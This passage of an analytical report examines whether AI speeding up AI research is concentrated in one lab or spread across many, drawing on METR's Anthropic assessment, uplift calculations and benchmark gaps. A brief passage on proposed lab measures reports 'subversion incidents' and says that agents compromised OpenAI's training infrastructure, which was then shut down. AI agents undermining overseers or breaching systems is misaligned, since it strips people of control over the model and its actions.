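For example, if D is 20, K is 4 and d is 5, the single model needs 10^20 examples to reduce the error to 0.1, and the team needs about 10^8.

This gap comes from an unequal comparison. The calculation lets the team benefit from the thin surfaces but treats the single model's data as if it could lie anywhere in the 20-dimensional space. Even a crude program that copies the answer from the most similar example it has seen would learn at about the team's rate without a router, because that example usually lies on the same surface as the new case.

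The proof also assumes at first that the tasks have almost nothing in common. Liao and colleagues relax this assumption in an appendix and conclude that the team keeps an advantage unless the tasks overlap completely. But for the same example, their formula gives a result less favourable to that conclusion.

| Share of structure that the tasks have in common | Examples the single model needs for each one the team needs |
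|---|---|
| 0% | About 1 trillion |
| 50% | About 30,000 |
| 80% | About 1 |

At 80% overlap the advantage disappears, although it would return if the target error were much smaller. High overlap seems plausible because writing, programming and answering questions share much of their language, knowledge and reasoning.

The paper also argues that a single model has to compromise because it uses the same parameters for every task. If the best value of some parameter is 2 for one task and 6 for another, training may set it to 4, making the model worse at both. Liao and colleagues call this the "average trap" and show that the penalty grows with the distance between the model's parameters and the best ones for each task. But their comparison of learning rates assumes a model large enough to fit all its training data, and such a model has to compromise much less.

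Routing can introduce errors of its own, because the router may pick the wrong specialist. When the router is a neural network, the bound on its error rate grows with the square root of the number of specialists. Mistakes can also build up as agents pass work along. Suppose each of ten agents in a chain adds an error of the same size. If each step makes incoming errors 1.5 times as large, their combined effect on the final result is about 113 times that of a single original error. If each step halves incoming errors, it is about twice that of a single error. Liao and colleagues therefore recommend steps that filter out mistakes, such as checking and voting.

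They acknowledge that teams of agents often fail in practice, and say this is because the agents are poorly arranged. That may be right, but the same explanation could be given for any failure, which makes the theory hard to refute. The theorem requires only that the total error weight be finite, which is true of both chains in the example.

Even a sound proof would barely help distinguish single-lab from distributed acceleration (the likelihood ratio is close to 1), because one lab can run a team of specialists. Labs also build routing into individual models through a design called mixture of experts, in which a router sends each input to a few specialised parts of the network. Liao and colleagues treat this design as a case of their theory. The link to many organisations comes from a further claim that teams of moderately sized models could match the largest ones at a fraction of the cost.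 If that is true, groups without a frontier lab's budget could do frontier research.

### Intelligence as a social process

The argument from social intelligence relies more on history than on cost. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of social organisation. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language let people build on knowledge without rediscovering it, and writing, law and bureaucracy stored more of that knowledge in institutions. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding how the whole system served the economy. Language models learn from the written record of all this. Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from billions of people and eventually trillions of agents working in shifting groups, with intelligence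 growing the way a city does.

Evans and Agüera y Arcas's most concrete evidence comes from inside single models. They took part in a study of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning often resembles a conversation among people who question, check and correct one another. The researchers strengthened this pattern and concluded that it explains the models' higher accuracy on hard problems. Training that rewarded only accuracy also made the pattern more common.

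This finding concerns variety within one system, which a single company can own. It may even support the case that acceleration comes from one lab. Trammell was concerned that copies of one model share blind spots, but if a model can produce useful disagreement by itself, its developer has less need of outsiders.

The historical evidence is open to a similar objection. Human growth was social, but the culture spread only among humans and left the other apes roughly where they were. A company full of cooperating agents could pull far ahead of its competitors in the same way.

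Evans and colleagues regard the internal debates as a beginning. They write that today's reasoning models produce a single conversation, whereas effective groups have hierarchy, specialisation and structured disagreement. They also expect most groups to include people. These replies are partly convincing, since voices from one training run probably share mistakes that a separately trained model would catch. But a single company can also have hierarchy and specialisation. The argument needs evidence that systems from different developers contribute something that one developer can't reproduce, which the essay doesn't provide. Its remark that the intelligence explosion "is already here" also makes the claim hard to test.

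### Chips and the companies that make them

A lab can improve its software alone, but it needs other organisations to make its chips. Forethought describes two hardware loops in addition to the software loop. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research that semiconductor companies do now, and the resulting better chips run better AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories, which make chips for more AI and better robots. The table gives Forethought's rough estimates of how each loop would behave once AI had automated it. Effective compute is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it.

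| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI labs | Training a model: about 3 months | 50% | 10^12-fold |
| Chip technology | Research at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Updating factories and making new chips: many months | 65% | 10^6-fold |
| Chip production | Mining, construction and factory work | Building factories: years | 80% | 10^5-fold with energy captured on Earth |

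The slower loops are more likely to produce acceleration. Historically, each doubling of the total research put into hardware came with about five doublings of computation per dollar, compared with Forethought's central estimate of 1.2 doublings for software. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so any improvement in the robots themselves makes growth accelerate. Forethought estimates a 75% chance of acceleration from software and chip technology together and a 90% chance from all three loops, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation and war.

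Each added loop also brings in more companies. A software explosion needs only algorithms and existing chips, which one company might own. Improving the chips gives some power to semiconductor firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Expanding production involves mines, power stations and builders, so China and the Gulf states could play a large part. Forethought therefore expects power to be more widely distributed when progress depends on hardware.

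Timing weakens the hardware argument. Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, and the software feedback loop also has the shortest delay, so one lab could be far ahead before the first AI-designed chips reached a data centre. The argument is strongest if software progress doesn't accelerate by itself, which Forethought considers about as likely as not. In its gradual scenario, improvements in software and chip technology are together too weak to produce acceleration, so growth starts at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024 and becomes very fast only as factories multiply.

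A chain of many firms can also depend completely on one of them. For example, ASML is the only company that sells the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips. If every firm in the chain is necessary, many firms have bargaining power, but losing any one of them could stop the process, so this is a mixed case. Forethought claims only that power would be more widely spread, which can be true even if the chain is fragile.

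### Results that would count against each argument

If a lab lost access to other organisations' papers, models and tools and still kept accelerating for two years, that would be strong evidence against every version of the distributed position. It would also be strong evidence against them if one leading lab stopped releasing models and publishing research, and progress elsewhere fell back to its old rate. If the distributed position is right, followers should keep pace with the leader, but this is weaker evidence because a shared supply of chips could have the same effect.

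If trade among specialists drives acceleration, frontier labs should get a growing share of their research tools and training methods from outside. Those tools and methods should also measurably shorten the time between model generations. The prediction fails if the labs speed up while the outside share falls. Teams of agents from several suppliers should also beat the best single model on AI research tasks at equal cost, and keep doing so as new models appear. If each new frontier model can do alone what last year's best teams did, the advantage is temporary. Tomašev and colleagues would look for groups that regularly solve problems no member can solve alone, but such groups could also appear inside one company.

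Agent companies' dependence on a few labs' models can be tested when a supplier withdraws a model or sharply raises its price. If acceleration is spread over many organisations, these companies should be able to switch models within weeks and do AI research about as well as before. If their output stays well below its previous level for months, the supplier was essential.

The best test of the social intelligence argument compares three groups that have the same computing budget and work on the same AI research problems. One group consists of copies of the strongest available model, another of varied agents from one developer, and the third of agents from several developers. If the argument is right, the group from several developers will make the most progress, and its advantage will grow as more independently built systems join. If one developer's varied agents do just as well, social intelligence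 may still matter, but it gives no reason to expect acceleration to be spread over many organisations.

If the hardware argument is right, AI should first take over a substantial part of chip research or production. Computation per dollar or the number of chips should then grow faster than before, and AI capabilities should accelerate after the new chips arrive. If capabilities accelerate for several years while chip performance and output stay on their old trends, the hardware loops aren't the cause. If chip output rises first, but only because investors paid for more factories, the hardware matters but the feedback from AI to chipmaking is missing.

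## What research productivity figures show

Single-lab and distributed acceleration both require AI to be speeding up AI research somewhere. The best evidence of such a speedup comes from Anthropic, where METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, had staff working from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025.

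### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The METR team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a longer list of the material reviewed, including forecasts for a future model and Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the project. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

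The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a page of notes on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) puts the new slope on METR's chart at about 29 points a year, which would make the old slope about 15.

METR's 95% confidence interval for Anthropic's speedup, a factor of 1.5 to 2.8, accounts for noise in the scores, assuming the method is right. When METR changed the method, the central estimate moved between 1.1 and 2.9. METR also wrote that it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. So Anthropic very probably did speed up, but the size of the change is much less certain, and a factor of 1.1 would be too small to matter much.

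METR is confident that the extra speed did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If so, AI supplies 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without AI Anthropic would be moving at about 1.18 times its old pace. The guess applies only to the current speed-up, because METR thinks other factors probably played a part when it began in late 2025. METR also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life".

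The result surprised some well-informed people. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, partly because Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier.

### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up are also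 missing. Outsiders therefore have to take the 80% figure on trust.

METR has earned some of that trust by disclosing unflattering facts about the exercise. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

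Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be right, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure about it, so seeing it might leave readers less certain.

In an earlier public risk report, published in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two, which the public wording did not reveal. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Whether the factor was above or below two mattered because Anthropic's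 safety policy treats a doubling as a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The redactions are weak evidence about where acceleration comes from. Anthropic evidently believes it knows things its rivals don't know and could use, as we would expect if acceleration came from one lab. But companies would also guard their secrets if it came from many interacting systems, so the likelihood ratio is probably only a little above 1.

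### What the figure of 1.4 measures

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of how much the trend steepened fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Each estimate is a ratio of the new slope to the old one, so it depends on both. The 1.9 and 1.4 are therefore not the separate paces of Anthropic and the other labs.

A ratio of 1.4 for everyone's models can come from different pairs of slopes, and the ratio alone can't distinguish between them. If the line through everyone's models now rises at Anthropic's 29 points a year, its old slope was about 21, compared with about 15 for Anthropic alone. The ratio would then be lower than Anthropic's because the industry was already moving faster than Anthropic before October 2025, and no rival need have sped up since. If the slope instead rose from 15 to 21, progress across the industry would have sped up from Anthropic's old pace.

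METR offers two explanations for the difference between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 probably exaggerates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case adding the others' scores distorts the trend and 1.9 is the better estimate.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival account in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024. Reasoning models appeared in mid-to-late 2024. Developers train them to work through a problem before replying, using reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The slope of OpenAI's best scores on the public index roughly doubled at about that time. Anthropic's slope did not change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Each lab sped up once. The industry as a whole did not speed up twice, which would have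 left it moving four times as fast as before. So nostalgebraist asks why the break in METR's data can't simply be large-scale reasoning training, arriving about a year late at Anthropic.

If this is correct, METR's measurement has little to do with AI doing research. A method developed at one lab would have reached another, which counts as progress passing between organisations, but it would produce only a one-time gain. Epoch AI's industry-wide analysis supports the first part of this explanation. Three of its four measures show strong evidence of acceleration, and the best fit uses separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models, with the reasoning line roughly two to three times as steep. Several other curves also fit well, so the shape of the data doesn't settle the question.

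METR's attribution to AI draws on more than the slope, but outsiders can't see the other evidence. Public figures also pose a problem for nostalgebraist's account, because OpenAI seems to have sped up again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) discusses figures that OpenAI published for 13 models trained since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested the base models, which have been through only the first and largest stage of training, on a fixed sample of its own code. Their log-perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next piece of text better, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Reasoning training comes after that first stage, so it can't have directly caused the speedup, although reasoning models may have helped to prepare the training data.

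This factor of seven doesn't measure capability, so it shouldn't be compared with METR's 1.9. A model trained on more code, or on code closer to OpenAI's own, will predict that sample better without getting much better at anything else. Larger training runs also lower log-perplexity, and METR's confidence about compute applies only to Anthropic. Still, a sharp change at a second lab within about four months of the first makes it less likely that Anthropic is accelerating alone.

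### A steeper line or a single jump

Even Anthropic's own data can be fitted with more than one trend line. Claude Mythos Preview, from a new family of models above the company's Opus models, scored far above its predecessors when it appeared in April 2026. With the few scores available that spring, starting a new trend line at the preceding Opus model made progress look more than four times as fast. dprkay instead fitted a trend with both a one-time jump at Mythos and a change in slope, and got a new slope 1.63 times the old one. Allowing ten weeks for the use of Mythos to affect research raised the ratio to 1.69.

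A one-time jump in progress and a sustained faster pace suggest different causes. A lab can get a jump by training one unusually large model, after which progress may return to its old pace. If AI is speeding up the research, the faster pace should continue. METR rejects the idea that there was only a jump, and dprkay agrees, concluding that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached about 2 times only recently.

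Mowshowitz concedes that with public models alone, one could argue for a step at Mythos and no other change. In Mowshowitz's view, the unreleased models, which outsiders can't test, rule out that explanation and raise the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

Hiring is another possible cause. According to dprkay, METR quoted 11 Anthropic researchers, one of whom said hiring was the biggest factor in the speed-up, while another said it was one of the two biggest. A third researcher's favoured interpretation appears in the report only as a "redacted non-AI factor".

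### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

The first step separates software from chips. The growth rate of effective compute, g, is the sum of the growth rates of training compute and software efficiency. Let s be the share of g that comes from software, and suppose that compute keeps growing at its old rate. If software progress becomes x times as fast and the total doubles, then

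2g = x × sg + (1 − s)g, so x = (1 + s)/s

If software supplied half of the old growth, it now has to improve three times as fast to explain the doubling. If it supplied two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates a speedup of about 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the doubling is uncertain and AI may not have caused all of it.

The second step separates the contribution of researchers from that of their experiments. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas model, which is the CES formula with ρ = 0, and gives labour and experiment compute equal weight. If compute keeps growing as it did before, doubling the pace of software progress takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, which gives a researcher uplift of 4 to 9.

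The third step is why her estimate is about 10. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, and the human workforce is growing at about its old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising to hold the new pace. Anthropic has already had several months of faster progress, so today's uplift has to be higher than the uplift that started it. For example, if software progress is 2.5 times as fast and ideas are now 25% harder to find than they would otherwise have been, research input must be 2.5 × 1.25 = 3.1 times as large, and squaring that gives 9.8.

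The 25% is a made-up figure, and the true one could be much larger. At the growth rates in Tadepalli's estimates, a lab improving its software 2.5 times as fast as before is a full doubling ahead of its old trend after about six months. If r is 1.07, the next doubling then takes 1.9 times as much research, and the same calculation gives an uplift of about 23. An uplift of 10 is therefore a fairly conservative estimate if the acceleration has lasted half a year, but a better one if it is more recent.

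Cotra uses an uplift of 10 to mean that a researcher gets ten days' work done in every day, with thinking, reading and typing all sped up. Ten people would usually get less done than that, because they have to coordinate. She calls the estimate very uncertain.

The uncertainty in METR's figure also grows at every step. The table applies Cotra's first two steps to different estimates of Anthropic's pace. It includes only the 80% of the extra speed that METR attributes to AI, and it sets s to 0.5.

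| Overall pace, relative to before | Pace with AI's contribution only | Software progress | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.16 | 1.3 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.64 | 2.7 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 6.0 |
| 2.9 | 2.52 | 4.04 | 16 |

METR's full range is therefore consistent with anything from a mildly helpful assistant to a sixteenfold speed-up, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. The result depends almost as much on the equal weights. In the 1.9 row, giving labour a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5 lowers the uplift from 6.0 to 3.6, and a weight of 0.3 raises it to 20.

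A little evidence suggests that compute deserves a large weight. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the chips allocated to one kind of training for them fell by 59% within a week. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that other models took up about 85% of the freed chips, so researchers clearly had other experiments waiting. This fits a lab that is short of chips, but one week at one company isn't enough to determine the exponent on compute.

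Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from internal models. Cotra says this matches her answer surprisingly well, and it does, but such self-reports have a poor record of accuracy. Her calculation also can't confirm METR's finding, because it starts from the doubled pace and works backwards.

### Task shares, code and surveys

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. This is probably the most useful of the weaker measures, because it covers research as a whole, not just coding. But Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and people still supervised the work.

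The figure also makes a tenfold uplift less plausible. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the other 74% at their old speed, research would go only 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. To reach 10, the part that people still lead would have to go 7.4 times as fast. That's possible, since AI helps with human-led work too, but it seems unlikely when AI can't yet contribute much by itself to the most important parts of training. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating it by the end of that year. It assumes that the remaining tasks are about as easy to hand over as the first quarter was.

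Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated the uplift to research as a whole from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and coding and other work combine in the same Cobb-Douglas way as labour and compute did above, the best division of time stays at half and half. Researchers then get 8^0.5 = 2.8 times as much done. Kwa concludes that the uplift from coding agents alone is above 2 under every standard model.

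That floor comes from the extreme case in which every piece of research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even instant coding could then only double the output of someone who used to code half the time, so their code output would also double at most. Since code output rose eightfold, the fixed-proportions case seems to be wrong, unless much of the extra code is wasted.

The extra code may be wasted. One commenter on Kwa's post says that easier coding lets people test more product ideas, but they find good ones about as often as before. Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and says that others at METR disagree with the modelling assumptions and the conclusion. The estimate's strength is that its assumptions are explicit, so readers can see which one is likely to fail.

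Staff surveys are weaker evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it concluded that one such survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the framing was poor, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". In another set of self-reports, discussed in a thread on wunan's LessWrong page, heavy users of Claude reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3. One commenter points out that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

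A researcher can accurately report a large speed-up from AI even when the lab gains very little. For example, the researcher might use AI to finish in an hour a set of charts that would once have taken a day, but that weren't worth making before. A randomised trial, which assigns tasks to be done with or without AI, would avoid relying on anyone's impressions. But researchers running one with software developers reported in early 2026 that more and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The ones who remained were probably those AI helped less. Several also ran more than one agent at a time, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

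Infobae (October 2026), in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, reports from a securities filing that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. One quarter earlier, the factor was 8, though measured against a slightly different baseline. Kwa's formula converts a factor of 45 into an uplift of 6.7, which would mean that researchers became more than twice as productive between spring and summer. More likely, code has become so easy to produce that counting it no longer measures much.

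OpenAI's September figures have similar limits. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. Until June, agents worked fewer total hours than people. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth of users each used more than $7,000. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown significantly. Over the previous six months, agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' output. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures.

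### Measures that labs could report

In 2026, researchers proposed measures for directly tracking the automation of AI research. They want companies and independent organisations to collect the figures, with government support.

One measure is the capital share of research spending. Suppose a lab spends $100 million on researchers and $100 million on compute, a capital share of 50%. If it then spends another $200 million on agents that do research work, the share rises to 75%. Automation should raise the share, but so does buying chips for larger training runs. The measure is much more useful if labs report the compute for agents separately.

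Another measure is how researchers divide their time. If AI takes over coding, researchers should spend more of their day choosing experiments and interpreting results. A lab where they still spend half the day writing code has probably not automated much, even if it runs many agents. Time records would also help with Kwa's calculation, which depends on how much of the job was coding before automation.

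The proposal also includes counts of subversion incidents, in which AI systems undermine the people overseeing them. These counts measure control more than speed, but control and speed can affect each other. OpenAI shut down part of its training infrastructure on 20 July after discovering that agents had compromised it. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

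OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, published in November 2026, compares spending on agents with the cost of human labour and looks at where researchers spend their time. Neither measure shows whether a lab's discoveries were its own.

### The same measurement at several labs

METR's finding alone barely helps distinguish single-lab from distributed acceleration. A doubling of Anthropic's pace is consistent with Anthropic pulling away from other labs or with every lab's pace doubling. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, which is some evidence against chips as a common cause. But labs also share other suppliers, such as the companies dprkay mentions that build practice environments for reinforcement learning. If one of these companies uses AI to build better environments and sells them to four labs, all four speed up, and each may credit its own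 researchers.

Measurements made in the same way at several labs would separate the possibilities much better.

| Measurement at each lab | Single-lab acceleration | Distributed acceleration | Common-cause acceleration through chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in pace, on one index that includes unreleased models | Large at the leader, small elsewhere | Large at most labs | Large at most labs |
| Timing of the change | After the leader automates its own research | After new methods or tools arrive from other organisations | After compute starts growing faster |
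| Change in software efficiency | Large at the leader only | Large at most labs | Small |

In a fourth possible pattern, two or three labs automate their research separately and each speeds up soon afterwards. Anthropic's break in late 2025 and OpenAI's in February 2026 would fit that pattern, but they would also be consistent with the two companies learning from the same sources. Records of what each lab took from outside would help distinguish between these explanations, but labs probably want to publish those records least.

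OpenAI has released the most material for a comparison, including an "OpenAI ECI" in its November report that is the nearest match to Anthropic's AECI. The slopes of the two indexes are hard to compare, though, because each lab built its own and the benchmarks in one may reach their maximum scores sooner than those in the other. METR already warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI research abilities of public models are also getting harder to measure. An outside evaluator would need to run the same fresh, private tests on old and new internal models from every lab and fit the trends in the same way.

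Google has begun to publish data on how well its models do real work inside the company. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these data and OpenAI's with the time horizons that people extrapolate from capability scores. By extrapolation, the best models would complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success on 1 September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The internal figures may be too low, because everyday requests can be vague or impossible, and Anthropic may be ahead of both companies. A constant gap between benchmarks and real work would not distort measurements of acceleration, but Naam finds that the gap is widening, which would mean that benchmarks also exaggerate the pace of progress. If that holds at Anthropic, part of METR's 1.9 is progress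 on tests that doesn't carry over to research.

Naam criticises Anthropic for releasing less detail than OpenAI, which matters because Anthropic makes the strongest claim of acceleration. There seem to be no comparable figures for Chinese labs. Outsiders can score their released models, but the scores don't show how much of the work AI did or how much compute went into it. A Chinese lab that had automated little of its own research would make a particularly good comparison. If its pace had doubled since late 2025 while its compute grew as before, it would be hard to argue that the acceleration comes from within a single lab. If its pace had not changed, the gains would appear to be limited to the labs that automate.

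## How far rivals and open-weight models trail the leader

Outsiders can't inspect most labs' research, but they can test the models that labs release. If one lab is accelerating on its own, its rivals should trail it by more and more time. Public scores up to December 2026 show no clear sign of this among the leading labs, but they exclude unreleased models.

### The leading labs

On 23 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with 169 points. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 168 and both Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 166. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so Google trailed the leaders by two to three months of progress. That three-point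 gap is about the size of the error in the scores. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, the leader that summer, ran from 159.3 to 165.8.

Which model leads depends on the subject. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reported that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored only 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first on GDPx, a benchmark of high-value professional work, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) still called it bad at software engineering. Software skill probably matters more than mathematics for automating AI research, so a lab could trail on the overall index and still have the better model for speeding up its own work.

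A model's score can also change after it is first published. Lee's overall figures were 166 for Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1, but by 23 October they were 169 and 166. Epoch refits the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, which can shift earlier scores by a few points, as the website Globaia notes. Scores that differ by only two or three points are therefore safe to compare only if they come from the same fit.

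That makes the latest jump hard to judge. According to Globaia, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, five points above the October leaders. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two. Epoch's straight line, fitted to leading models released up to June, put the frontier at 168.6 in late November. The 90% range for the next leading model was 165 to 175, so 174 is high but consistent with the old trend, even before allowing for refits.

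Individual models have lost the lead quickly since GPT-4, which held it for 352 days from March 2023. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models after GPT-4, up to June 2026, with a median of about seven weeks in the lead. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of these, at 98 days. Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader, so a stricter rule would make some leads longer.

Labs hold the lead for much longer than models do, because the model that overtakes the leader often comes from the same lab. In Epoch's September 2026 scores, OpenAI led from September 2024 to June 2026, apart from two spells totaling about six weeks when Google was ahead. Anthropic's Fable 5 then took the lead. OpenAI's margin never grew steadily during those 21 months. It was 7.5 points ahead of its nearest rival when o1 came out in December 2024, 3.1 points ahead when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, 1.2 points ahead in February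 2026 and 5.8 points ahead in late April. Anthropic erased that 5.8-point margin in seven weeks.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's best scores have also risen at nearly the same rate since late 2025, when METR's speed-up of about 1.9 times at Anthropic began. Anthropic's rose by 12.5 points in the 197 days between Claude Opus 4.5 and Fable 5, and OpenAI's rose by 11.4 points in the 198 days between GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro. Two models per lab give only a rough measurement, but the similar rates are hard to reconcile with Anthropic accelerating alone. They fit about equally well with labs learning from one another, automating separately or sharing a supplier.

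A lead is good evidence for single-lab acceleration only if it is larger than the error in the scores, persists after each rival releases a new top model, and widens from one generation to the next. The length of a lead is weak evidence by itself, since GPT-4 led for a year when AI could not yet do much AI research.

A lead can appear to widen temporarily because labs release models at different times. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google released in early September, scored 157, 12 points below Anthropic and OpenAI's level in October. Gemini 4 Argon then cut that gap by nine points.

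Rival labs and open-weight developers are also getting harder to separate. In mid-August, the newest models from xAI and Meta scored about 156 and 155, while Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157. The error ranges overlap, but an open-weight developer did at least as well as two of America's best-funded labs.

### Estimates of the open-weight lag

The open-weight lag measures how long companies with closed models keep sole control of a level of capability. Because it compares open-weight models with those companies as a group, it is less direct evidence about any one lab than the standings above.

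Epoch AI published its first ECI-based estimate of the open-weight lag in October 2025. It drew one line through the best scores to date and another through the best open-weight scores, then averaged the gap between them from January 2023 onwards. Open-weight models trailed by an average of 3.5 months, which the headline gives as three, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. In ECI points, the average gap was 7, with an interval of 0 to 14. The gap varied widely over that period. Open-weight developers needed about 14 months to match GPT-4, but in the summer of 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was on par with the best closed model.

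In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated the lag with a different method. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, and the average gap was 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11. This is very weak evidence that open-weight models have fallen further behind, though Epoch describes the lag as slightly larger than before. Four months is well inside the earlier interval, and the two methods average over different things.

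Epoch counts an open-weight model as having caught up when the leading model is "not significantly better." It resamples its benchmark scores many times and treats the two as level if the open-weight model wins in at least 5% of the samples, so a model can catch up while its best estimate is still lower. If the open-weight model must have the higher score outright, the average lag grows from four months to six.

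#### A lag that grows every day

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag on a different scale, the Progress Index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. It counts the days between the first time a publicly available closed model scored as high as an open-weight model and the release of the open-weight model's weights. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Fable 5.1 had reached the same level.

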